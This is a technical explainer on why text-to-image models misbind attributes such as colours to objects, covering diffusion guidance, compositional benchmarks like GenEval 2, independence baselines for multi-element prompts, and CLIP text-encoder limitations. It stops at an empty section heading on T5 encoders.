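# Attribute binding failures in text-to-image models and what they show about combining conditions

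## How a prompt steers an image model, and the ways it fails

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many of the best-known ones, including DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. The pictures often look excellent, but when a prompt makes several demands at once, the model can leave out something the prompt names or put a colour on the wrong object. The second error is a failure of attribute binding, which means putting each attribute on the object the prompt assigns it to.

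Take the prompt "a red cube beside a blue sphere". Each phrase in it is a condition, the general term for anything a person supplies to a generative model to narrow what it produces (a tag on a document counts too). A faulty picture will usually show one of these:

- an omission: the red cube stands alone, or the sphere is there but grey;
- a swap: a blue cube sits beside a red sphere, so that every word of the prompt still matches something in the picture;
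- leakage: the cube is red and the sphere blue, but the table under them has turned red as well;
- a fusion: there is one object, a cube with bulging sides, part red and part blue.

All four failures occur in real systems. Feng, He and colleagues (2022), in *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, describe the first three in Stable Diffusion. In their example of a swap, the prompt "a brown bench in front of a white building" produced a white bench and a brown building. They concede that counting missing objects as a binding failure stretches the term, but omission was the bigger problem. On short prompts like "a red apple and a yellow banana", about two thirds of Stable Diffusion's images lacked at least one of the two objects. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, call this "catastrophic neglect" and show a prompt for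 a bowl and a blue cat that produced a bowl but no cat.

*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists fusion among the known faults of its own model, Parti. A prompt for the Great Pyramid in front of Mount Everest gave hybrids of the two, and baseballs next to tennis balls came out yellow and fuzzy. Yu and colleagues noticed that a colour tends to spread to objects whose own colour the prompt leaves open, so the table in the example above would be at more risk than the sphere. They also found that all of these errors become more likely as prompts get more complex. They picked their examples from the lower-ranked outputs, so the list shows what kinds of error exist but gives little indication of how often they occur. Parti generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text, rather than by diffusion,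 so stepwise denoising cannot be the whole cause of these errors.

### Denoising and the score

To train a diffusion model, developers add a known amount of random noise to real images and have a network estimate the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the noise the network estimates, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats until the image is clean. Stable Diffusion typically takes 50 such steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the process as refining coarse structure into fine detail. Chefer and colleagues correct the image as it forms, but they stop after the first 25 steps because the last steps no longer change where objects are, so a sphere that is missing by then is unlikely to appear.

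The network's estimate has a second reading. The score is the direction in which a noisy image should change to become more probable; formally it is the gradient of the log-probability, $\nabla_z \log p(z)$, where $z$ is the noisy image. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, give the link between the two, with $\sigma$ for the amount of noise at the current step:

$$\epsilon(z) \approx -\sigma \, \nabla_z \log p(z)$$

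The minus sign is there because adding noise moves an image away from plausible images, and subtracting it moves the image back. When the network takes a condition $c$ as an extra input, $\epsilon(z,c)$ estimates the same quantity for $p(z \mid c)$, the probability of the image given the condition.

For a text-to-image model, $c$ is the prompt in numerical form. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The vectors then influence the image through cross-attention, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) used to condition diffusion models on text. At each step, every patch of the unfinished image has a set of weights over the prompt's tokens that sum to one,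 and it takes in information from each token in proportion to its weight. As Chefer and colleagues point out, nothing in this mechanism ensures that every token gets a large weight in at least one patch. The mechanism also doesn't ensure that "red" gets its weight in the same patches as "cube".

### Guidance

Most text-to-image diffusion models do not use the conditional estimate as it stands. They exaggerate it, with a method that Ho and Salimans call classifier-free guidance, and which *Generative Models* (2026) traces through GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series. During training, the procedure replaces the condition with an empty placeholder in a random share of cases, so that one network learns both the conditional and the unconditional estimate. During generation it computes both at every step and combines them:

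$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z,c) = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

The same formula, rearranged, is $\epsilon(z,c) + w\,[\epsilon(z,c) - \epsilon(z)]$. The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes, and $w$ sets how far to overshoot in that direction. At $w = 0$ nothing changes. (Some texts count from another zero: in *Generative Models* a weight of 0 ignores the prompt altogether, and the push away from the unguided score begins above 1.)

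The reason this should work is Bayes' rule. The probability that a noisy image fits the condition, $p(c \mid z)$, is proportional to $p(z \mid c)/p(z)$. Take logarithms and then gradients, and the division becomes a subtraction:

$$\nabla_z \log p(c \mid z) = -\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\,[\epsilon(z,c) - \epsilon(z)]$$

So the bracket acts like the gradient of an implicit classifier that nobody trained, and guidance favours images which that classifier would confidently label with $c$. Ho and Salimans note that the equation holds for exact scores, and that with a network's estimates the bracket need not be the gradient of any classifier. Guidance also reduces variety. In a toy example with three classes of points, they show that the related method of guiding with an explicit classifier moves each class away from the other two and concentrates it in a smaller region as the strength increases.

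More guidance does not necessarily fix muddled colours, because it amplifies the prompt's effect on the network's estimate, including any mistakes. The bracket compares the whole prompt, $c$, with no prompt, and does not compare "a red cube beside a blue sphere" with "a blue cube beside a red sphere". If the encoder's vectors for those two sentences lead the network to nearly the same estimate, the bracket is nearly the same for both, and no value of $w$ will separate them.

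### Two ways to combine conditions

The methods so far use joint conditioning, in which one model receives all the conditions in a single input. Output composition instead runs the model once per condition and combines the outputs mathematically. In *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) do this with diffusion models by adding up, at every step, the differences that "a red cube" and "a blue sphere" each make to the model's output. With a single condition, their method reduces to classifier-free guidance. They suspect that systems like DALL-E 2 struggle because a fixed-size vector has to hold the entire description, however long it is.

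With joint conditioning, the encoder and then the attention layers must preserve the link between "red" and "cube". With output composition, each run has only one colour and one object, so there is nothing to mix up within a run. However, neither run's prompt mentions the other object, even though both sets of estimates apply to the same image. Output composition also assumes that the conditions are independent of one another once the image is fixed, which may not be true of a given pair.

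### Several objects, or one

Attribute binding is only a problem when there is more than one object to bind to. Two colours can be assigned to two objects in two ways, one colour each, and $n$ colours to $n$ objects in $n!$ ways, only one of which is right. A representation that records which concepts are present but not which belong together gives no basis for choosing the right assignment. CLIP's representation is close to this. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) reports that CLIP can recognise attributes in an image but does no better than chance at matching them to objects, as in "a yellow sphere and a gray cube". Imagen and Stable Diffusion could sometimes match them in the same tests. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that CLIP does encode some information about objects, but in a form too irregular to be of much use.

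The prompt "a blue panda" also has two conditions, but both must be true of the same animal, so there is only one way to combine them. This is a conjunction on one item. A bare list of concepts, {blue, panda}, loses nothing that matters, and attributes can't be swapped because there is no second item.

A prompt with only one object can still fail. Pandas are black and white in practically every photograph, so a model may draw them that way even when the prompt asks for another color. Yu and colleagues found that Parti could produce statues of Abraham Lincoln in a polo shirt and a baseball cap, but many of the outputs showed him in the clothes he wears in famous statues and paintings. The model had no second figure to confuse him with, but it had learned strong expectations about what Lincoln wears. Parti also had trouble putting a horse on an astronaut's shoulders, and when the prompt asked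 for a rhinoceros beetle the size of a tank, it mostly shrank the scene around the beetle.

The distinction matters for text, because tags on a document all describe the same document. An author, a date and a quality rating form a conjunction on one item, much like the blue panda. The many experiments on cubes and spheres therefore mix two kinds of trouble, and only one of them obviously carries over. (Not quite cleanly, to be fair. A document can quote a second author or discuss another decade, and then there is something to confuse after all.)

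### The early record

In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) reported that the system was worse at binding attributes to objects than GLIDE, OpenAI's earlier diffusion model. DALL-E 2 works in two stages. The first turns the caption into a CLIP image embedding, a single vector that summarises a picture, and the second, a diffusion model, turns that vector into a picture. GLIDE has no such intermediate vector. They tested binding with the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", and suspected that DALL-E 2 did worse because the CLIP embedding does not explicitly tie attributes to objects. When they computed the embedding of an existing picture and decoded it again, the colours of two objects sometimes changed places. Misreading a caption cannot explain this, because the process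 starts from a picture, although the decoder could be at fault as well as the embedding. They had also kept GLIDE's text pathway in the second stage, hoping it would help with binding, but it helped little.

The first outside tests followed within weeks. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) tested the system on fourteen deliberately difficult prompts, with ten images for each. Five prompts produced at least one entirely correct image, but no prompt produced ten. When a caption named two or three objects, the system almost always showed all of them. The stated features generally appeared too, though not always on the right object. One prompt described a donkey and an octopus holding the two ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. Every image contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and some many-legged creature, but none showed more than one of the relations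 correctly.

Fourteen prompts is a small sample. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) ran a more systematic study, using 75 prompts about relations between things. On average, only 22.2% of participants agreed that an image matched its prompt.

Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) studied leakage in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*. "A fish and a gold ingot" gave a golden fish in all twelve images, while "a fish and an ingot" never did. Over six such pairs of prompts, the shared property appeared in 97.2% of the test images and 15.2% of the controls. Nouns could leak too, and "a zebra and a street" mostly produced a street with a zebra crossing. Rassin and colleagues wrote these prompts by hand to bring out the effect, so 97% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use, and they note that more explicit wording usually removes the leakage.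 They also saw less leakage in Stable Diffusion and guessed that this was because it often failed to follow the prompt in the first place.

*Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) repeated the Conwell and Ullman test of DALL-E 2 with its successor, DALL-E 3. Agreement rose for every relation, and for simple ones such as "on" and "near" it rose from under 40% to over 80%. But *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) still lists attribute leakage among its limitations and traces it to CLIP-based text encoders.

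### The question for text

A text predictor is a language model trained to continue documents, so the text it is given steers what comes next. Someone might start with an author, a date and a quality level and want to know whether the continuation will match all three. Suppose each condition holds 90% of the time when used alone. If the failures are independent, all three will hold about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The real rate could be higher. It could also be far lower if a famous author's name pulls the text toward that author's own period whatever date was given, much as the name Lincoln can lead an image model to add a frock coat. Researchers have measured this kind of failure longest in image models.

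## How often combined conditions fail

That 90% is a made-up figure. Measured figures come from benchmarks, which in this field are fixed sets of prompts paired with a judge that decides whether each image fits its prompt. The judge is usually another program, because few teams can pay people to check thousands of images every time a model changes. Much of the disagreement over these figures is about the judges.

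### GenEval and T2I-CompBench++

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt released GenEval in 2023. It has 553 short prompts of six kinds: one object, two objects, a coloured object, a count from two to four, a relative position (above, below, left or right), and colour attribution, where two objects each have their own colour. Only colour attribution tests attribute binding directly. The objects all come from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. An object detector trained on COCO draws a box around each object in the generated image, and the boxes are compared to determine relative position. CLIP classifies each object's colour with the background masked out.

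GenEval's usual strict score is a joint success rate, because an image counts only if everything the prompt asked for is right. *Self-OPD* (2026) gives the example of "a photo of a white handbag and a red giraffe", for which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew a white handbag and an orange giraffe. That image earns 0 under strict scoring and 0.5 under a looser version, which gives credit for each part and so is not a joint success rate.

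T2I-CompBench++ is broader, covering the binding of colours, textures and shapes, spatial relations in two and three dimensions, other relations such as "holding" or "wearing", counting, and complex prompts that mix several of these. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model wrote some of the prompts in the original version, including one about the complex flavours of an aged wine, for which no image is clearly right or wrong. According to *DynEval* (Baiju, Shikarkhane and colleagues, 2026), a model that answers questions about images scores attribute binding, and an object detector scores spatial relations. The results are graded scores, so 0.8 for colour doesn't mean that 80% of the images had the right colours.

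Some of these scores hardly distinguish one model from another. Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues (2025) tested six models on T2I-CompBench++ in *Infinity and Beyond*. Colour scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.83, but for relations like "holding" all six models scored between 0.308 and 0.316. It is more likely that the score is insensitive to differences between the models than that all six are equally good at these relations.

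### Benchmark drift

When GenEval came out, its judge agreed with people on 83% of images. Kamath and colleagues rechecked the judge on eight models released between 2022 and 2025, with three annotators per image and over 23,000 annotations in all. They asked separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether the objects were well formed, so that an ugly but correct image would still pass.

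By human count, Stable Diffusion 2.1 gets 42.5% of the GenEval prompts right and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gets 93.1%. Gemini's score rises to 96.7% when a language model first adds detail to the prompts (a later section explains why this helps). On the original prompts, the automatic judge gave the two models 44.8% and 75.4%, which is about right for Stable Diffusion but 17.7 points too low for Gemini.

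The fault lies mostly with the detector. It was trained on COCO photographs, which show toothbrushes in bathrooms and in people's hands, and where things in the sky tend to be birds. When a newer model, Bagel, correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labeled the toothbrush "bird" and the image failed. The position rule also works poorly for prompts like "suitcase under a table", because the two boxes overlap in any sensible picture. The detector did better when image models still produced pictures that resembled COCO. Kamath and colleagues use the term "benchmark drift" for the growing mismatch between an unchanged judge and changing images.

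GenEval scores can also overstate a model's ability. According to *i1* (2026), developers now commonly fine-tune on the BLIP3o-60K dataset, which raises GenEval scores without raising scores on other benchmarks.

Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *SANEval*, found weaker agreement when they compared three automatic judges with human ratings of the same 500 images. GenEval and T2I-CompBench++ had essentially no correlation with the human ratings (−0.030 and −0.016). Their own judge, which crops out each object and has Gemini 2.5 Flash name its colour, shape or texture, reached 0.222, but only 0.104 when they stopped rounding the human averages. They left out objects that the older detectors had no label for, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't fully explain the low correlations. The absolute level of these automatic scores, including SANEval's, deserves little weight.

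Fewer studies report human judgements for each skill. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 ways an image can go wrong and had people mark the results. On colour binding, Flux and three models of the Stable Diffusion 3 family succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, against 40% for the older SDXL. With about 30 prompts per skill, the difference between 93% and 97% is one image. Shape binding was much worse, from 3% for SDXL to 60% for Flux, and counting was 0% for all five models. Hayes and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke failures, so the 0% applies to hard cases.

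### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 to be harder in a controlled way. Its 800 prompts each contain 3 to 10 elements, with 100 prompts for each number of elements. An element is an object, an attribute, a count or a relation, so "three pink pigs" has three and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. A template fills in the words at random from 40 objects, 18 attributes, 9 relations and the counts from two to seven, which produces odd scenes like "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo".

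For the human scores, annotators marked each element on a checklist. An image is correct at the prompt level only if every element is correct. With rewritten prompts, Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba, had the best scores, 85.3% at the element level and 35.8% at the prompt level. Without rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image led with 84.4% and 31.0%.

The failures concentrate in a few skills. Gemini got 99% of objects and 91% of attributes right, but only about 70% of counts and spatial positions. Qwen-Image did worse on relations, getting 60% of positions and 71% of verbs such as "chasing" right. Kamath and colleagues add that many of the attribute errors are binding errors, which occur when the prompt gives different attributes to different objects.

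### The independence baseline

Suppose each element comes out right with probability $p$, whatever happens to the others. Then a prompt with $n$ elements succeeds with probability $p^n$. This is the independence baseline. If real prompts fail at about that rate, the errors are merely compounding. If they fail clearly more often, one condition is disturbing another, and the usual word for that is collapse. For GenEval 2 the baseline is an average over the eight lengths:

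$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{n=3}^{10} p^n$$

With $p = 0.853$, the terms fall from 62% at three elements to 20% at ten, and their average is 38%. The measured score was 35.8%, so compounding error alone appears to explain it.

The average is misleading, though. Kamath and colleagues also give prompt-level success at each length, for prompts without rewriting, where $p$ is 0.844 for Gemini and 0.820 for Qwen-Image. Here are those figures beside the matching baselines, all in per cent:

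| Elements | Gemini, baseline | Gemini, measured | Qwen-Image, baseline | Qwen-Image, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 58 | 55 | 58 |
| 4 | 51 | 58 | 45 | 46 |
| 5 | 43 | 42 | 37 | 40 |
| 6 | 36 | 36 | 30 | 34 |
| 7 | 31 | 18 | 25 | 10 |
| 8 | 26 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 22 | 12 | 17 | 4 |
| 10 | 18 | 4 | 14 | 2 |

The baseline fits well for up to six elements. Beyond that, both models mostly fall short of it, and at ten elements they almost never succeed. Each measured figure comes from about 50 images, so single rows are noisy, and Gemini's 4% is two successful images. But the baseline predicts nine, and if it were correct, two or fewer would occur only about three times in a thousand.

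The simple baseline treats counts and colours as equally difficult. Uneven difficulty lowers the joint rate. Two elements with success rates of 99% and 69% both succeed 68% of the time, compared with 71% for two elements at 84%. Giving each kind of element its own rate corrects for this. With Gemini's rates, "two metal toys" should succeed 63% of the time. The ten-element prompt "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" should succeed 22% of the time, and no ten-element prompt that the template allows has a predicted rate below 14%. The difficulty of counts and relations therefore does not explain a success rate as low as 4%.

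Errors within one image are also correlated, which raises the share of prompts with every element right. If the flamingos are missing, their number, their colour and the playing are wrong too, so four errors spoil one image instead of four. The effect is clear in weaker models. Flux.1-dev got 67.0% of elements right, for which the baseline predicts 11% of prompts fully correct, but the actual figure was 15.3%. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the baseline predicts under 1%, and the actual figure was 2.5%.

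Something must therefore outweigh the correlation on long prompts, and the obvious explanation is that each element becomes harder to get right when there are more of them. If the errors were independent, Gemini's success rates would imply about 83% accuracy per element on three-element prompts and 72% on ten-element ones. Element accuracy by prompt length would settle the question, but Kamath and colleagues break it down only by model and skill. SANEval provides similar evidence. Pramanik and colleagues found that the average colour score fell from 0.62 in prompts with one object to 0.41 in prompts with more than ten, and the shape score fell from 0.37 to 0.13. This is weak support, because their judge's scores match human judgments poorly and small objects are hard to detect in a crowd.

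The 84.4% figure was measured on elements inside long prompts, so any interference between elements has already lowered it. A proper baseline would multiply the success rates of conditions tested alone. Those rates are probably higher, so the true shortfall is probably larger than the one in the table, and the good fit at three to six elements may make the models look slightly better than they are.

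### Models released in 2026

The GenEval 2 scores available for 2026 models come from the benchmark's automatic scoring method, Soft-TIFA. It uses Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, to answer one question about each element of the prompt, and records the probability of the right answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates element-level accuracy, and the geometric mean estimates prompt-level accuracy. Flux.1-dev got both counts wrong in its image for "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", which had an arithmetic mean of 0.71 and a geometric mean of 0.01.

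The geometric mean is lenient when the judge is unsure. If the judge is certain that nine elements are correct and gives the tenth a 10% chance, the image scores 0.79, although a person would probably fail it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 44.6 by geometric mean and 31.0 by human count. The numbers below are therefore not comparable with the baseline, and *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) warns that the geometric mean is not the proportion of constraints passed.

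*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) reports that FLUX.2-Klein-9B, a fairly small open model, scored 34.2 on the geometric mean and 79.1 on the arithmetic mean, about level with Qwen-Image a year earlier (33.8 and 80.8). The paper's own system turns the prompt into a checklist, tests each image against it, and edits or regenerates until every item passes or it has run the image model 32 times. It scored 71.5 with an average of 13.6 runs. *Look Back to Move Forward* reports 84.3 for another system that plans and retries. The EPIC result calls for some caution because part of the system's checking uses a larger model from the same Qwen3-VL family as the judge, and the two may miss the same errors.

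Retrying works because long prompts are difficult but not impossible. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a search through candidates from GPT-Image-1 and Nano Banana (a nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) that found a fully correct image for each of the 800 prompts, according to both the automatic judge and the researchers' own inspection. Some prompts already leave little room for improvement. In *CAST* (2026), FLUX.2-dev averages at least 0.95 on 150 of the 800. Small gains on the benchmark mean little, because generating only one image per prompt introduces 2.4 points of noise for FLUX.2-klein, according to *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026).

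*GenOlympiad* (2026) gives closed models a harder test, covering nine abilities that include spatial reasoning, text rendering and physical consistency. Nano Banana Pro has a strict score of 23.9, GPT-Image-2.5 has 14.9 and GPT-Image-2 has 10.2. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, its score rose to 33.0, but spatial and 3D reasoning improved very little. Little of this concerns attribute binding, so the results are better evidence of the models' general limits than of swapped colours.

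### The dispute over scaling

Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, argue that making models larger will not mend composition. Their survey covers negation, counting and spatial relations, and claims that success collapses when a prompt combines them. They measure interference with a ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{measured joint success}}{\text{product of the separate success rates}}$$

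A $\rho$ of 1 means independence. In the hypothetical illustration, three skills each succeed 70% of the time. If they were independent, all three would succeed together 34.3% of the time, but a $\rho$ of 0.58 lowers this to about 20%. With the real numbers in the GenEval 2 table, Gemini's $\rho$ is close to 1 up to six elements and about 0.2 at ten, which supports the claimed collapse for long prompts but not for short ones.

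Their argument against scale is weaker. They cite the technical papers on DALL-E 3 (2023) and Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) for the claim that larger models gain little on single skills and still fail badly on combined ones. They also point out that satisfying many constraints at once is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. But that result concerns worst cases, and placing three kinds of object in a picture is far from one.

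Between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, human-rated accuracy on GenEval 2 rose from 22% to 70% for counts and from 12% to 70% for positions. Those models differ in more than size, however. Shahabadi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing Infinity, a model that builds an image from coarse to fine scales, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters and the same text encoder. With the larger version, GenEval scores rose from 0.59 to 0.77 for colour attribution, from 0.27 to 0.58 for position and from 0.60 to 0.78 for counting. On T2I-CompBench++, scores barely changed for complex prompts (0.38 to 0.40) or for relations in depth. The scores are automatic, but the same judge scored both sizes. The claim that larger models cannot do better therefore looks too strong for colours, counts and simple positions.

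On prompts with ten elements, the human score was 0% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% for Gemini. If a model got each element right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right about 60% of the time. Better accuracy on single elements could therefore still raise the joint rate a lot, provided that accuracy holds up in crowded prompts.

The rising scores don't cover negation. GenEval 2 has no prompts such as "no flowers". FineGRAIN includes them, and on these prompts human raters passed 46% of SDXL's images, 46% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's and 25% of Flux's. These results, each based on about 28 prompts, show no sign of progress, but all three models date from 2024 or earlier.

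## What the text encoder preserves

SDXL, which did much worse at colour binding than Flux and the Stable Diffusion 3 models, encodes the prompt with CLIP alone. The newer models add T5, a much larger encoder that Google trained only on text. Much else changed between those models, so the comparison proves little about encoders, but the way OpenAI trained CLIP gives a specific reason to suspect it.

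### Contrastive training

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a single vector. According to *oboro* (2025), the training data were 400 million images with their captions. At each step the training program takes a batch of these pairs and computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$ in the batch. The loss for image $i$ is

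$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count. The loss falls when the image's own caption scores higher than the other captions. A second term does the same for each caption against all the images. As *IsoCLIP* (2026) points out, nothing in this loss pulls related images together, or related captions.

Suppose the image shows a red cube beside a blue sphere. The other captions in the batch might be about a wedding or a bicycle, so the word "cube" is enough to pick the matching caption. It matters which object is red only if the batch also contains a caption like "a blue cube beside a red sphere", and a random sample of web captions almost never does.

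An encoder could therefore do well in training with a very crude method, which is to give each word a fixed vector and add them up:

$$t_1 = v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{cube}} + v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{sphere}}$$

$$t_2 = v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{cube}} + v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{sphere}}$$

Both sums contain the same four vectors, so $t_1 = t_2$, and no image network could tell the two prompts apart. Researchers call this representation a bag of words. CLIP's text network is a transformer, in which words influence one another's vectors, so its output does not have to be a bag of words.

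### Missing, or present but unmatched

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, first repeated the usual test. They compared each computer-generated image of two objects with its correct caption and with a caption that had the attributes swapped. The correct caption had the higher similarity 58% of the time for simple coloured shapes and 50% of the time, the same as guessing, for a set of animals.

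They then trained linear probes on the image vectors and the text vectors separately. Each probe is a simple classifier that predicts which of eight colours one object has from a finished vector. They kept CLIP frozen and tested the probes on combinations absent from their training. On the coloured shapes, the probes were right 96% of the time from image vectors and 100% from text vectors. On the animals, the figures were 95% and 100%.

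Koishigarina and colleagues compare these figures with the 12% expected from random guessing, which is too low a baseline. A bag of words still contains the two colours in the scene, and picking either one would be right about half the time. The probes also score far above that. The control experiment is harder to interpret. They trained networks to detect which attributes were present without linking them to objects, and probes on those networks still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. A true bag of words could not give 85%, so the control networks presumably kept some binding information.

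Probes can still recover binding information as the number of objects grows. Text probes stayed above 80% accuracy, while image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%. Another test used pictures of up to 35 objects. All were green spheres and red cubes, except that half the pictures also contained a single red sphere. A linear classifier on the image vector detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time. The red sphere adds no new colour or shape, so it would hardly change a bag of concepts.

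It may seem odd that both networks encode the binding and yet the matching is at chance. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the image vectors for the original and the swapped scene, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ the vectors for their captions. The right caption beats the wrong one by $u_1 \cdot (t_1 - t_2)$ for the original scene and by $u_2 \cdot (t_2 - t_1)$ for the swapped one. These two margins add up to

$$(u_1 - u_2) \cdot (t_1 - t_2)$$

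The brackets are the directions in which the outputs of the image network and the text network change under the swap. If those directions are perpendicular, the sum is zero, and whenever CLIP gets one scene right it gets the other wrong. Accuracy is then 50%, even though neither network has lost the information about the swap.

Koishigarina and colleagues compared the directions that the image probes and the text probes use, and found a cosine similarity of 0.20 for the shapes and 0.09 for the animals, where 1 would mean the same direction. Their fix, LABCLIP, multiplies every text vector by one learned matrix. They trained the matrix with a contrastive loss that included captions with swapped attributes as extra negatives. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on the shapes and from 50% to 94% on the animals. The matrix has about 590,000 parameters. Retraining all of CLIP, which involves 428 million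 parameters, gave 100%.

The gains were smaller on real photographs. In the swap test of SugarCrepe, a benchmark of subtly altered captions, LABCLIP scored 74% against CLIP's 62%, but only 68% when the training captions came from a less similar collection. LABCLIP was also slightly worse than CLIP at classifying pictures of single objects.

Ramesh and colleagues suspected that the CLIP image vector was the reason DALL-E 2 swapped colours between objects. If such vectors record the binding in simple scenes, as these results suggest, the decoder looks more likely to be at fault than it did in 2022. That is not certain, because a probe has to extract only one fact, while a decoder has to use all of them at once.

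Matching single words to parts of an image, instead of a whole caption to a whole image, does not by itself fix attribute binding. In *ABE-CLIP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared single words with image patches and found that "red", taken from "a yellow cylinder and a red cube", could match the patches of the cylinder. They had to adjust the word vectors before matching them to patches.

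### The vectors that reach the image network

Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's vectors for individual tokens and never uses its similarity score. But CLIP's loss acts directly on only one of these vectors, the one for the end-of-text marker that closes the prompt. CLIP's text network is also causal, meaning that each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "a red cube and a blue sphere", the vector for "cube" can reflect "red" but not "blue", while the vector for "sphere" can reflect both. Stable Diffusion pads the sequence to 77 tokens with more end-of-text markers, so with a short prompt most of the vectors are padding.

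Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024), in *Magnet*, investigated which of these vectors carry a colour. They encoded an object with and without its colour ("blue apple" and "apple"), then swapped some vectors between the two encodings before generating pictures. When the end-of-text and padding vectors came from the encoding without the colour, the pictures looked realistic but lost unusual colours like the apple's blue. When only the object's vector came from that encoding, the pictures stayed closer to the original results, which looked more like paintings than photographs. This evidence comes from a few examples and does not include a measured rate.

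Padding does not reliably preserve colour. Padding vectors resemble the end-of-text vector less the later they come in the sequence, and the resemblance falls faster for "blue apple" than for "red chair". Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the later padding has lost part of the prompt, so the apple reverts to its usual colour. This is a failure to combine a colour with a single object, and it starts inside the encoder. In a prompt with two objects, a bird and a car, the attention maps for the two nouns stayed separate but those for the padding mixed both, which could explain why attributes leak between objects and why objects fuse.

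Earlier work had found that image quality suffers without the padding, so Zhuang and colleagues left it in place and shifted the vector of each object instead:

$$\hat{c} = c + \alpha\, v^{\text{pos}} - \beta\, v^{\text{neg}}$$

For the cube in "a red cube and a blue sphere", $v^{\text{pos}}$ is the difference that "red" makes to the vector for "cube" when the phrase stands alone, and $v^{\text{neg}}$ is the difference that "blue" makes. Both estimates are averages over five similar objects. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grow as the padding gets further from the end-of-text vector, so the adjustment is stronger for unusual combinations.

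Human annotators checked the results on 240 prompts with two coloured objects. Of the objects that appeared, 74.0% had the right colour, up from 59.1% for plain Stable Diffusion 1.4. The share of objects that appeared rose only from 65.8% to 68.6%. Attend-and-Excite, the method of Chefer and colleagues that acts on attention, improved this share more than it improved colour, with 84.6% of objects present and 66.2% of those in the right colour. Better text vectors evidently help more with wrong colours than with missing objects.

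### Better vectors for the same image network

In *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) tested how well Stable Diffusion 1.4's image network could do with ideal text vectors. They froze the network, collected good pictures for a prompt such as "a red book and a yellow table", and adjusted the prompt's vectors directly, without the encoder, until the network denoised those pictures as accurately as possible. With the adjusted vectors, automatic scores for newly generated images rose from 0.36 to 0.75 for colour, from 0.43 to 0.73 for texture and from 0.36 to 0.59 for shape.

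The image network could therefore draw many of these scenes when given the right input. But the scores are an upper limit on what a text encoder could achieve, because vectors fitted to pictures of the correct scenes can contain details that no encoder could work out from the words.

Their practical method, WiCLP, is a single linear layer between the encoder and the image network. It computes each token's new vector from the old one and its neighbours within a window of $s$ tokens on either side:

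$$c'_i = W^\top [c_{i-s}; \ldots; c_{i+s}] + b$$

The brackets mean that the vectors are joined end to end. Zarei and colleagues trained $W$ and $b$ with the ordinary denoising loss on a small set of well-composed images, with everything else frozen. They report improvements of 16% for colour, 15% for texture and 10% for shape on Stable Diffusion 1.4, well short of the ceiling. Using the layer only in the first fifth of denoising gave a competitive score, which makes sense if the composition forms early. The layer also improved colour by 14% on PixArt-α, which uses T5, so image networks can make poor use of the output of encoders other than CLIP.

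### T5 and language models as encoders

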